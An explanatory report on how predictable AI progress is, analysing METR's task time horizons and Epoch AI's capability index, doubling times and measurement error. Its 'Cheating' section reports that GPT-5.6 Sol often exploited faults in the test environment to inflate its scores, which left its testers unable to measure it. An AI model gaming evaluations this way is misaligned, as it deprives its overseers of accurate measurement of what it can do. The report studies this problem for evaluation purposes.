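# How Predictable Is the Short-Term Pace of AI Progress? Evidence from Reasoning Models and Agents

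## What it means for AI progress to have a predictable pace

The pace of AI progress is the rate at which the most capable AI systems get better at the tasks people give them. Many of the measurements come from two organisations: METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests how much AI systems can do on their own, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that gathers test results from across the field. Both have found rapid improvement and have drawn trend lines that extend past their latest measurements. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out that large bets on AI infrastructure depend on how fast AI is advancing, and they presume that METR's chart has persuaded many people of AI's future investment returns. A trend line can guide such investments only if it reliably predicts progress over the coming months, and rapid improvement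 so far doesn't guarantee that.

### Models, agents and tests

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date, and models lose this status quickly. Epoch AI's frontier record begins with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Three years later, GPT-5.4 Nano, one of OpenAI's small models, scored far above it.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering, which takes more computation per use. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Epoch AI counts every model released after February 2025 as a reasoning model, so the distinction between reasoning and other models now matters mainly for interpreting older data.

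An agent is a model connected to tools and run in a loop to carry out tasks with many steps. The model writes a command, a program executes it and returns the result, and the model chooses what to do next. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated web page of results, uses "scaffold" to mean the software that supplies the tools and manages the loop. An agent's score therefore depends on both the model and its scaffold.

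A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. Epoch AI's index of general capability combines 59 benchmarks, including chess puzzles, competition mathematics and SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from open-source projects. Many benchmarks consist of verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can check. Such tasks also suit reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, credits this training with gains in coding and mathematics, but notes that it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Benchmark scores can therefore improve faster than ability at work that a program can't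 mark.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models solve nearly everything on it. Scores then stop rising even if the models keep improving, so a flat stretch on a chart may reflect the test's limits rather than slower progress. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) observed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that individual benchmarks saturate "increasingly quickly", and METR's own tests soon had the same problem. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged its task collection from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that would take a person eight hours or longer. METR's *February 2026 progress report* already described the enlarged collection as "now nearly saturated".

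### Fast, regular and forecastable

Progress is fast if the measured quantity rises a lot in a short time. It is regular if the measurements lie close to a simple curve. It can be forecast if a curve fitted to existing measurements passes close to future ones. People use "predictable" for all three, often in the same argument. To see how they differ, suppose that every three months a test measures the length, in minutes, of the longest task the best model can complete.

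| Month | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 70 | 75 | 80 | 158 |
| Series B | 10 | 16 | 25 | 40 | 63 | 66 | 68 |
| Series C | 10 | 16 | 25 | 40 | 63 | 100 | 158 |

Series A and series C are both fast, growing about sixteenfold in eighteen months. Series C grows by a little under 60% every quarter. Series A makes nearly all of its gains in two jumps, so its average growth rate, though correct, would have misled anyone who used it to plan a particular quarter.

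Series B is identical to series C for the first year. An analyst at month 12 would find a near-perfect fit in either and would expect a reading of 100 at month 15. For series C that is right. For series B the reading comes in at 66, and nothing in the first five numbers could have given warning. Regularity describes the data already in hand, whereas a forecast also needs whatever produced those data to keep operating. (Speed is a separate matter again: a series that crept from 10 to 10.6 minutes in equal steps would be regular and easy to forecast, and slow.)

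Series B is a crude version of the logistic curve, an S-shape that climbs steeply and then levels off. METR notes that the left side of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in early data lead to very different estimates of where the curve will level off. METR gives this as a reason for not fitting logistic curves to its results, in which it had seen no sign of a slowdown. The argument is sound, but it also means that progress could level off fairly soon even if an exponential fits the early data well.

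Progress can also exceed the trend. Cotra found that a forecast she had based largely on METR's trend was much too low within two months of making it (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

A curve can be tested as a forecasting tool by fitting it to some of the data and checking how well it predicts the rest. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) does this with several candidate curves and compares their predictions. For an investor, the test should leave out the latest points, because extending a series is harder than filling a gap in the middle. The forecast also needs a stated range, or nobody can tell afterwards whether it failed.

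METR's chart is only partly comparable to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, though commentators often liken the two. A transistor count is a physical quantity, whereas the height of a point on METR's chart is, as Nguyen and Fithian stress, a statistical estimate that depends on the choice of tasks and can be improved or revised. They also point out that METR calculates each model's score without using its release date, so the method does not build in the exponential pattern and the growth is "entirely empirical". The regularity is therefore a real finding, but that gives no reason to expect it to last.

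### From doubling times to monthly growth

Researchers usually state exponential growth as a doubling time, the time in which the quantity becomes twice as large. If the doubling time is d months, the quantity grows over m months by a factor of

2^(m/d)

With a doubling time of 6 months, for example, a quantity doubles twice in a year, growing fourfold. In one month it grows by a factor of 2^(1/6), or about 1.12, an increase of 12%. The doubling time equals the number of months divided by the base-2 logarithm of the growth factor, so tenfold growth in 12 months means a doubling time of 12/3.32, or about 3.6 months.

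METR's best-known results take this form. They track the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model has an estimated 50% chance of completing. Kwa and colleagues estimate that it doubled about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025, and METR estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months for models released since 2023. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the recent pace at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

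| Doubling time | Growth in a month | Growth in three months | Factor in a year | Factor in two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 10% | 35% | 3.3 | 11 |
| 4.3 months | 17% | 62% | 6.9 | 48 |
| 3.6 months | 21% | 78% | 10 | 102 |

The monthly column makes the rates look closer together than they are. After two years, growing at 10% a month and at 21% a month gives results that differ by a factor of about nine. An error in the doubling time that hardly matters to a forecast for next month can make a forecast for the year after next badly wrong.

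A growth rate in per cent per month makes sense only for a quantity with a true zero, such as a length of time. Epoch AI's index has no true zero, so its growth is given in points. Its frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Growth of 21% in task length also does not imply 21% more useful work or revenue.

### Why a month is an awkward unit

Analysts get the figure of 21% growth per month by fitting a line through models released over a year or more and converting its slope, not by measuring growth in a particular month. Actual progress is uneven because improvements reach the public in releases. Epoch AI lists thirteen reasoning models that set a record on its index between September 2024 and June 2026, at intervals of 16 to 104 days. No model set a record in eleven of the 24 calendar months from September 2024 to August 2026, so a month-over-month series would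 show zero growth almost half the time.

The rate measured over a short period depends heavily on which releases start and end it. Between OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, the record rose by two points in 104 days, a rate of about 7 points a year. OpenAI's o3 followed 16 days later and added 2.4 points, a rate of about 55 points a year, and neither rate is a sensible estimate of the pace. Measurement error adds to the problem, because the uncertainty on a recent model's score is roughly three points either way, while the average gain is about 1.2 points a month.

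OpenAI built ten of the thirteen record-setting models, Google DeepMind two, and Anthropic one. Google DeepMind's best score on the index rose by about one point between the end of March and the end of October 2025, then by seven points in one day when it released Gemini 3 Pro. A shareholder in one laboratory faces much less steady progress than the industry-wide chart shows.

Test results are also delayed. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model and often takes longer to publish the result. It added Claude Opus 4.6 to its page 15 days after the release date listed by Epoch AI, and Gemini 3 Pro after 77 days. When METR updated the page in May 2026, it had no figure for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, both released in April, and it warns readers not to treat the page as a complete record of the most capable models. The most recent month or two on such a chart may therefore omit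 a model that advanced the frontier.

There is a gap between what laboratories have built and what they have released. Kwa and colleagues date each model by its first public announcement, the only date outsiders can use consistently. But a company can finish a model and hold it back, so the spacing of announcements reflects commercial and safety decisions as well as the speed of research. Outsiders rarely get to see unreleased work. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company gave METR unusual access, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. According to a summary by Globaia, METR's figure for Anthropic's benchmark trend was higher than the company's published one mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models.

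### Why trends follow the record-setters

Epoch AI fits its trend only to models that were the best on the index when they came out, because laboratories release many models that aren't meant to set a record. On 5 March 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro raised the record to 158.6 points. Twelve days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Nano, which scored 146.3, close to the best score of spring 2025. A trend fitted to every release would reflect both technical progress and companies' decisions about how many small, cheap models to sell. When METR re-measured 14 of its 33 models in January 2026, it similarly left some out because they had been far from the frontier on release and were unlikely to change the trend.

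The selection leaves only a few data points, thirteen over almost two years in Epoch AI's case. It also favours lucky scores, since a model is more likely to enter the list if its score happens to be too high than if it is too low.

A less obvious drawback of using records is that they can never fall, so a pause adds no point below the trend line. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 on 9 June 2026, and no model had beaten it by 1 September, when Epoch AI took its data. The trend line rose to 165 over that period, and its slope stayed the same because there was no new record to fit. Twelve weeks without a record is weak evidence of a slowdown, since the first two gaps in the series lasted about 14 and 15 weeks, but a real slowdown would look the same for its first few months.

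## How task time horizons are measured and how fast they have grown

Each point on METR's chart shows one model's time horizon. To calculate it, METR gives the same tasks to people and to AI agents, times the people, and counts the agents' successes. Since 2025, METR has changed the tasks, the choice of models and the testing software, and the estimated growth rate has changed with them.

### The tasks and their human times

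Kwa and colleagues started with 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cyber security. These tasks take a person between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine learning research problems, each nominally eight hours long. The team wrote the other 66, which are single steps that take 1 to 30 seconds, to measure models from before 2023.

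One of the shortest tasks, at three seconds, is to identify which of four file names belongs to a shell script. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A task of just under an hour is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a script that does it. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run about 30 times faster by writing custom code for a graphics processor. Software scores every task.

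METR times contractors who average about five years' experience in these fields. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as quickly as they can. For the 2025 paper, they made more than 800 attempts, which took a total of 2,529 hours. They succeeded on 236 of 249 attempts at the tasks lasting seconds, but only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer ones.

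METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If three people finish in 20, 30 and 45 minutes, the task counts as 30 minutes long, because the cube root of 20 × 30 × 45 is 30. A fourth person who gave up after an hour would not change the figure. When METR has no usable timings, it relies on estimates, as it did for 21 tasks in the 2025 paper.

### From runs to a horizon

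METR first tries a new model on a small separate set of tasks to choose a suitable scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the agent six times on each task in the main set (the 2025 paper used eight runs). Each run has a limit on time and on the amount of text the model may process. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated and rescore them.

METR counts each run as a success or a failure. Many tasks have only those two outcomes. For tasks with a graded score, METR sets a pass mark at human level. On RE-Bench, for example, the agent has to match the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

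The next step is to fit a curve that relates the agent's chance of success, p, to the human time for the task, t. Kwa and colleagues use a logistic curve in the logarithm of t, which can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

METR estimates two numbers for each agent. The steepness, β, describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length t at which the probability of success p is one half, because t/h is then 1.

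Suppose that an imaginary agent attempts ten tasks at each of five lengths, six times each, which makes 60 runs per length.

| Human time | Successes out of 60 | Success rate | Rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 47 | 78% | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 41 | 68% | 67% |
| 1 hour | 31 | 52% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 19 | 32% | 33% |
| 4 hours | 12 | 20% | 20% |

The best-fitting curve has h = 60 minutes and β = 1, so the agent's 50% time horizon is one hour. The same curve passes through 80% at a task length of 15 minutes, which is the agent's 80% time horizon. In general, the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β), because an 80% chance means odds of four to one.

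A successor with the same steepness and a horizon of two hours would complete 67% of the one-hour tasks instead of 50%, and 33% of the four-hour tasks instead of 20%. So success rates on tasks of any given length can change fairly modestly when the horizon doubles, even though the doubling looks dramatic on a chart.

METR's actual calculation also gives less weight to each task from a large family of similar tasks, so that no family dominates, and applies regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme values in the fit. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in the regularisation that had affected its published measurements.

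The method depends on the time a task takes humans being a reasonable guide to how hard it is for agents. This holds on average. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time accounts for about 80% of the variation in average success across tasks. But there are many exceptions. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that AI is weak at simple problems of spatial reasoning or intuitive physics, and that other tasks would take a person an extremely long time but an AI very little.

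### What a horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon describes a task's difficulty by how long it would take a person, not how long the agent works. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. They take fewer steps, look up less, and often write a working program in one go.

An agent with a two-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its chance of success can vary widely from task to task. METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest. Someone who wants to use an agent for one recurring job may therefore find it almost perfectly reliable or useless, whatever its time horizon.

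METR would count a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as a thousand-hour task, because many agents could divide them up. It uses "long task" to mean work such as debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only in light of the earlier ones.

The human times also come from people who are new to the work, whom METR compares to a new hire or a freelance contractor without an established employee's background. Kwa and colleagues used a few real changes to METR's own software to test how much this matters. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain the code, and the agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times. At that ratio, a two-hour horizon corresponds to about 7 to 24 minutes of a maintainer's work.

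For the same reason, an eight-hour horizon would not be enough for an AI to take over an eight-hour working day. Most jobs involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that company executives have nevertheless changed strategy because they think AI might replace whole departments. It also notes that METR's chart does not measure how many jobs AI can displace.

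Kwa and colleagues checked whether their tasks were too tidy to show the real trend. They rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the task was novel or the environment kept changing. Agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner halves. This suggests that the measured growth rate may hold for messier work, although the measured time horizons may be too long for it. The evidence is limited because even the messier tasks were scored automatically.

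### From two seconds to more than sixteen hours

METR has measured several models twice, first on the original 170 tasks and then on the 228 tasks of Time Horizon 1.1. The table gives 50% horizons.

| Model | Released | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes | 1 hour |
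| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 1 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 3 h 34 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | – | 16 hours or more |

The Time Horizon 1.1 figures up to Claude Opus 4.5 are as METR published them in January 2026, before it corrected the regularisation. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is the one Cotra gave in March, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR added Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026 and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on its current tasks, so the last row is a lower limit and is unsuitable for fitting a trend.

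The task time horizon rose more than twenty-thousandfold in the seven years from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.6, or about 14 doublings. Measurement error is unlikely to explain growth this large, since a factor-of-two error in either model's horizon would change the total by only one doubling.

The individual measurements are much less reliable. GPT-5's measured time horizon rose by 77 minutes when METR changed its tasks, although the model had not changed. Horizons from 2025 and 2026 are therefore comparable only if they come from the same version of the test. Comparing GPT-5's older figure with Claude Opus 4.6's newer one gives a little over fivefold growth in six months, while using Time Horizon 1.1 figures for both models gives a little over threefold.

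Kwa and colleagues also read samples of failed runs to see what had improved. Of 31 failures by a version of GPT-4 from November 2023, 12 involved repeating an action that had already failed. OpenAI's o1, released about a year later, did this in only 2 of 32 failures. Its most common fault was giving up too early, which accounted for half of its failures, though the tasks it failed were harder than those GPT-4 failed. An agent that notices its mistakes can keep working longer, so this kind of improvement directly lengthens the time horizon.

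### How the estimated doubling time fell

METR estimates the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of each model's time horizon against its release date. The result depends on which tasks and models are included and how far back the line begins. The familiar estimates of seven months and four months come from fits that differ in all three.

| Tasks | Models released | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
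|---|---|---|---|
| 170 (Kwa and colleagues) | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 3.4-fold |
| 170 | 2019 to late 2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 170 | since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| 170 | since 2024 | 109 days | 10-fold |
| 228 (Time Horizon 1.1) | since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 228 (Time Horizon 1.1) | since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The 2025 paper estimates a doubling time of 207 days, or just under seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Its trend line is fitted to 12 frontier models, starting with GPT-2, and the newest of them were already above the line. The paper notes that growth may have sped up in 2024, but with low confidence, because it had only seven frontier models from 2024 and 2025.

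The extrapolation depends heavily on which trend is used. If the long-term trend held, AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a person a month (167 working hours) starting around the middle of 2029. Using the trend since 2024 moves that date to about 2027.

For Time Horizon 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The new tasks all came from HCAST and had not passed METR's quality checks in time for the original paper. Most of the tasks it removed or revised had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes. METR also moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, a widely used program from the UK AI Security Institute. It found that this move explained little of the change in its estimates.

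The revision lowered the estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised those of GPT-5 by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%. These changes shortened the estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Part of the apparent acceleration therefore came from lower estimates for models that were by then nearly three years old. METR's explanation is that the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and so a slightly different trend.

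METR did not re-measure any model from before 2023. When it combined the old figures for those models with the new figures for later ones, the doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days. The doubling times of seven months and four months describe different periods, so both remained correct after Time Horizon 1.1.

The doubling time depends more on the starting date of the trend line than on the choice of tasks. With the original 170 tasks, moving the start from 2019 to 2024 shortens the doubling time by 44%. Changing the tasks while keeping the start at 2023 shortens it by 21%.

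Shorter windows also give less stable estimates. In an August 2025 LessWrong post, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 up to then. METR's later fit to models released since the start of 2024 gives 109 days on the original tasks. That fit includes newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.5, and with so few data points, each model added at the end can change the slope substantially.

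A re-analysis by Nguyen and Fithian gives another reason to be careful with the fastest estimates. They used results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They found that tasks of between about 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

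Frontier models crossed most of that easy stretch in 2024 and early 2025. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about 5 minutes on the new tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months later, had one of about an hour. Anyone who fits a trend line starting in 2024 counts this jump as ordinary progress.

Comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.5 avoids the problem, because both have horizons above 30 minutes. The horizon grew from 60 to 320 minutes in nine months, doubling about every 113 days. This compares only two models, but the result is close to the 3.6-month doubling time implied by the LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons*. It suggests that the faster pace since 2024 is real, but that a doubling time of 89 days probably overstates it.

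The way researchers estimate how long tasks take humans can affect measured growth as much as the choice of models. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days for 2024 models on the researchers' own tasks. The difference may come from SWE-bench Verified's task times, which are engineers' estimates of how long each task would take them if they already knew the code. These estimates were too low, especially for the easiest tasks. That shortens the horizons of weak models more than those of strong ones, which makes growth look faster.

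An error that affects all models alike distorts the trend less. If the tasks in a set are easier than their length suggests, every model's horizon comes out too high but the slope hardly changes, which is why Kwa and colleagues trust the trend more than any single estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, supports them on this point, finding that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

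### The 80% series

A 50% success rate is too low for many uses, so METR also publishes 80% horizons. Kwa and colleagues found that these were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons but grew at nearly the same rate, doubling every 204 days compared with 207 days for the 50% horizons.

On the original tasks, GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, according to METR results reported in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a collection of short posts on LessWrong. The same post gives 1 hour 32 minutes and 20 minutes for o3. The two models were released less than four months apart, and from o3 to GPT-5 the 50% horizon grew by 49% and the 80% horizon by 25%. The two horizons have grown at similar rates over years, but one can grow noticeably faster than the other over a few months.

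If the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is constant, the 80% horizon trails by a constant delay. An 80% horizon that is four to six times shorter is 2 to 2.6 doublings behind. With a doubling time of 4.3 months, the best models should reach 80% success on tasks of a given length roughly 9 to 11 months after they reach 50%. With the older figure of seven months, the delay would be 14 to 18 months. A business that needs 80% success should therefore expect to wait about a year after the headline 50% horizon reaches a given task length, and longer if it needs more than 80%.

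The measured gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is wider than the simplest model of agent failure predicts. In that model, to which the title of *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* alludes, an agent has the same chance of going wrong in every minute's worth of human work. Its success rate would then fall exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon would be 3.1 times as long as the 80% one. One likely reason for the wider gap is that, as in GPT-5's results, an agent may be nearly certain to succeed at some tasks of a given length and nearly certain to fail at others. This mixture flattens the curve of success rate against task length, because the agent can't do a few of even the short tasks.

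METR does not report horizons for 99% success because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate. It expects the trend at higher reliability to be similar, since the 50% and 80% trends are similar to each other, but no one has measured it.

### Longer tasks in the November 2026 update

By late 2025, frontier models could already complete many of the original tasks, most of which took people eight hours or less. METR was therefore building longer ones, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). Time Horizon 1.1 was a stopgap with 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the other 26.

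Within months, METR could no longer rely on the set of 228 tasks for the newest models. When METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on it in June 2026, the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five separate tasks, including a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

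*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, was published on 20 November. According to Newsroom America, it adds tasks estimated to take humans far longer than those in the original collection, as well as tasks that are more open-ended. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially on the updated chart, while models remained weaker at tasks that require judgment.

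The longer tasks remove the old ceiling, but they also make the human times harder to establish. Timing several experts on a one-hour task takes only hours of work, but a task of several weeks takes months of skilled work for a single data point. The readings for the strongest models therefore depend increasingly on estimates of how long people would need. They also come from a different mixture of tasks than the readings for GPT-4 or GPT-5. A much smaller change in the mixture in January had moved the doubling time by a fifth.

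The earlier measurements still give a rough idea of where the frontier should be. Claude Opus 4.6, released in early February 2026, has a time horizon of 12 hours, and a 40-hour working week is 1.7 doublings above that. The table shows when the best models would reach 40 hours, counting from that release.

| Doubling time | 40-hour horizon reached |
|---|---|
| 89 days | July 2026 |
| 3.6 months | August 2026 |
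| 131 days | September 2026 |
| 196 days | January 2027 |

At any of the growth rates estimated from data starting in 2023 or later, models released by the autumn of 2026 would reach a time horizon of one working week at 50% success. At the slowest rate, estimated from data that include the years before GPT-4, they would reach it by January 2027. A reasonable estimate for the best models of late 2026 is therefore about a working week at 50% success, and roughly one working day at 80% if the earlier ratio between the two horizons still holds.

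## How much error the time-horizon figures carry

Errors in time horizons can affect the level, as when METR measures ten hours for a model whose true horizon is five, or the slope, as when the trend line shows horizons doubling every four months but they really double every six. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the slope, but one that grows with task length does.

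Suppose model A has a measured horizon of one hour, and model B, released 13 months later, has one of eight hours.

| Case | Model A | Model B | Doublings in 13 months | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human times are correct | 1 hour | 8 hours | 3 | 4.3 months |
| All human times are twice too long | 30 minutes | 4 hours | 3 | 4.3 months |
| Only the long tasks' times are twice too long | 1 hour | 4 hours | 2 | 6.5 months |

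If every horizon is k times too long, models reach any given true horizon log₂(k) doublings later than the chart shows. At 4.3 months per doubling, a twofold error means a delay of about four months, and a tenfold error means a delay of about 14 months.

### Too few long tasks

METR needs both tasks a model can do and tasks it can't to estimate the model's horizon. Once a model solves many of the hardest tasks, the remaining ones put only a weak upper limit on the estimate. METR reports this uncertainty with 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of values that the data leave plausible. It calculates them by repeatedly resampling the tasks and runs at random and refitting the curve each time.

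The interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a span of 3.6 doublings, or nearly 16 months of progress at METR's measured pace. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) quotes METR's Joel Becker as saying that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to about eight or 20 hours. Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

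METR had just enlarged its task collection to prevent this. For Claude Opus 4.5, the enlargement cut the upper end of the interval from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Three weeks later, METR published its result for Claude Opus 4.6, and the upper end of that interval was 5.5 times the estimate. The result for Claude Mythos Preview, the next model to set a record, fell in a range where METR had almost no tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, so METR calls estimates above that length unreliable.

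Running the agents more times on each task would not make the horizon estimates much more precise. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of an agent's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs were independent. Precision therefore depends mainly on how many different tasks METR has, and long tasks are expensive. Lee calculates that timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000.

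The intervals also leave out the effect of METR's choices of method. The mistake in METR's regularisation had inflated recent horizons by up to a quarter. In March 2026, after METR had corrected it, METR's Alexander Barry (2026) checked how much other reasonable choices would change the estimates. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was the most sensitive to these choices.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
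|---|---|
| METR's published method | 12 hours |
| Same steepness of curve for every model | about 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Correction for random error in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, with the correction | 5 hours 20 minutes |

Every alternative in the table lowers the estimate, but all stay within the published interval. The private-task figure is lower because Claude Opus 4.6 did exceptionally well on the five public machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry considers the scores legitimate. He takes the drop as a sign of how much a few tasks can change the estimate.

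This sensitivity makes comparisons between successive releases very uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6 came out about ten weeks after Claude Opus 4.5, which had a published horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. The headline figures imply that the frontier time horizon more than doubled in that time. If the private-task figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is closer to the truth, the horizon grew by only about a third.

### Cheating

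METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment, or using methods the task forbids, to get a better score. It normally counts a run with cheating as a failure. This rule made little difference while cheating was rare, but in June 2026 METR found more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold.

METR calculated GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon in three ways.

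| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

The lowest and highest estimates differ by at least 4.6 doublings, or about 20 months of progress at METR's measured pace. Discarding the runs doesn't solve the problem, because it leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

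METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. Counting cheating as success credits the model for work it didn't do, while counting it as failure gives no credit for tasks it might have solved honestly. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* (2026) points out that under the standard rule, GPT-5.6 Sol comes out roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the state of the art, but it relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to do so, which means this judgment can't serve as an independent test of the trend.

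Cheating can affect the slope too. If newer models cheat more often, the standard rule lowers the latest points on the chart and makes progress look slower than it is. METR thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions influences how often models cheat, so the size of this effect may change whenever METR revises its tests.

### How long the tasks take people

METR's fit treats the human time for each task as exact, although it often comes from a few attempts or an estimate. Barry found that 80% of individual attempts fall within about three times a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within four times. Random errors partly cancel, but not among the longest tasks, which are in that group partly because their recorded times happen to be too high. Those tasks are probably shorter than METR's records show, which would make the strongest models' measured horizons too long.

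To estimate the size of this effect, Barry added extra random error to the human times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated backwards to times with no error. Models before Claude Opus 4.5 were hardly affected at the 50% level, while the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell by roughly 25 to 40%. Barry is wary of these numbers because the method extrapolates beyond the data. In a simpler test, he capped every task at eight hours, which reduced recent models' horizons by 10 to 15%.

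In ErnestScribbler's re-analysis, published on 29 November 2026, uncertainty in human task times changed the doubling time by less than 10% but affected the time-horizon levels more.

- Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%.
- Taking account of people's failed attempts, which METR ignores, raised horizons by 28 to 47%. Someone who gives up after three hours has at least shown that the task can take longer than that.
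- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is worth about five months of progress.

The choice of tasks has already changed the slope more than any of this. The move to Time Horizon 1.1 shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, which raised the implied growth over two years from 21-fold to 48-fold.

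The two estimates have overlapping confidence intervals, 129 to 211 days and 107 to 161 days. The overlap offers limited reassurance, because the intervals describe how much the result would vary with an entirely new set of tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) notes that the two collections share 155 tasks and are not independent replications. If changing about a third of the tasks can move the doubling time by a fifth, changing all of them could plausibly move it further.

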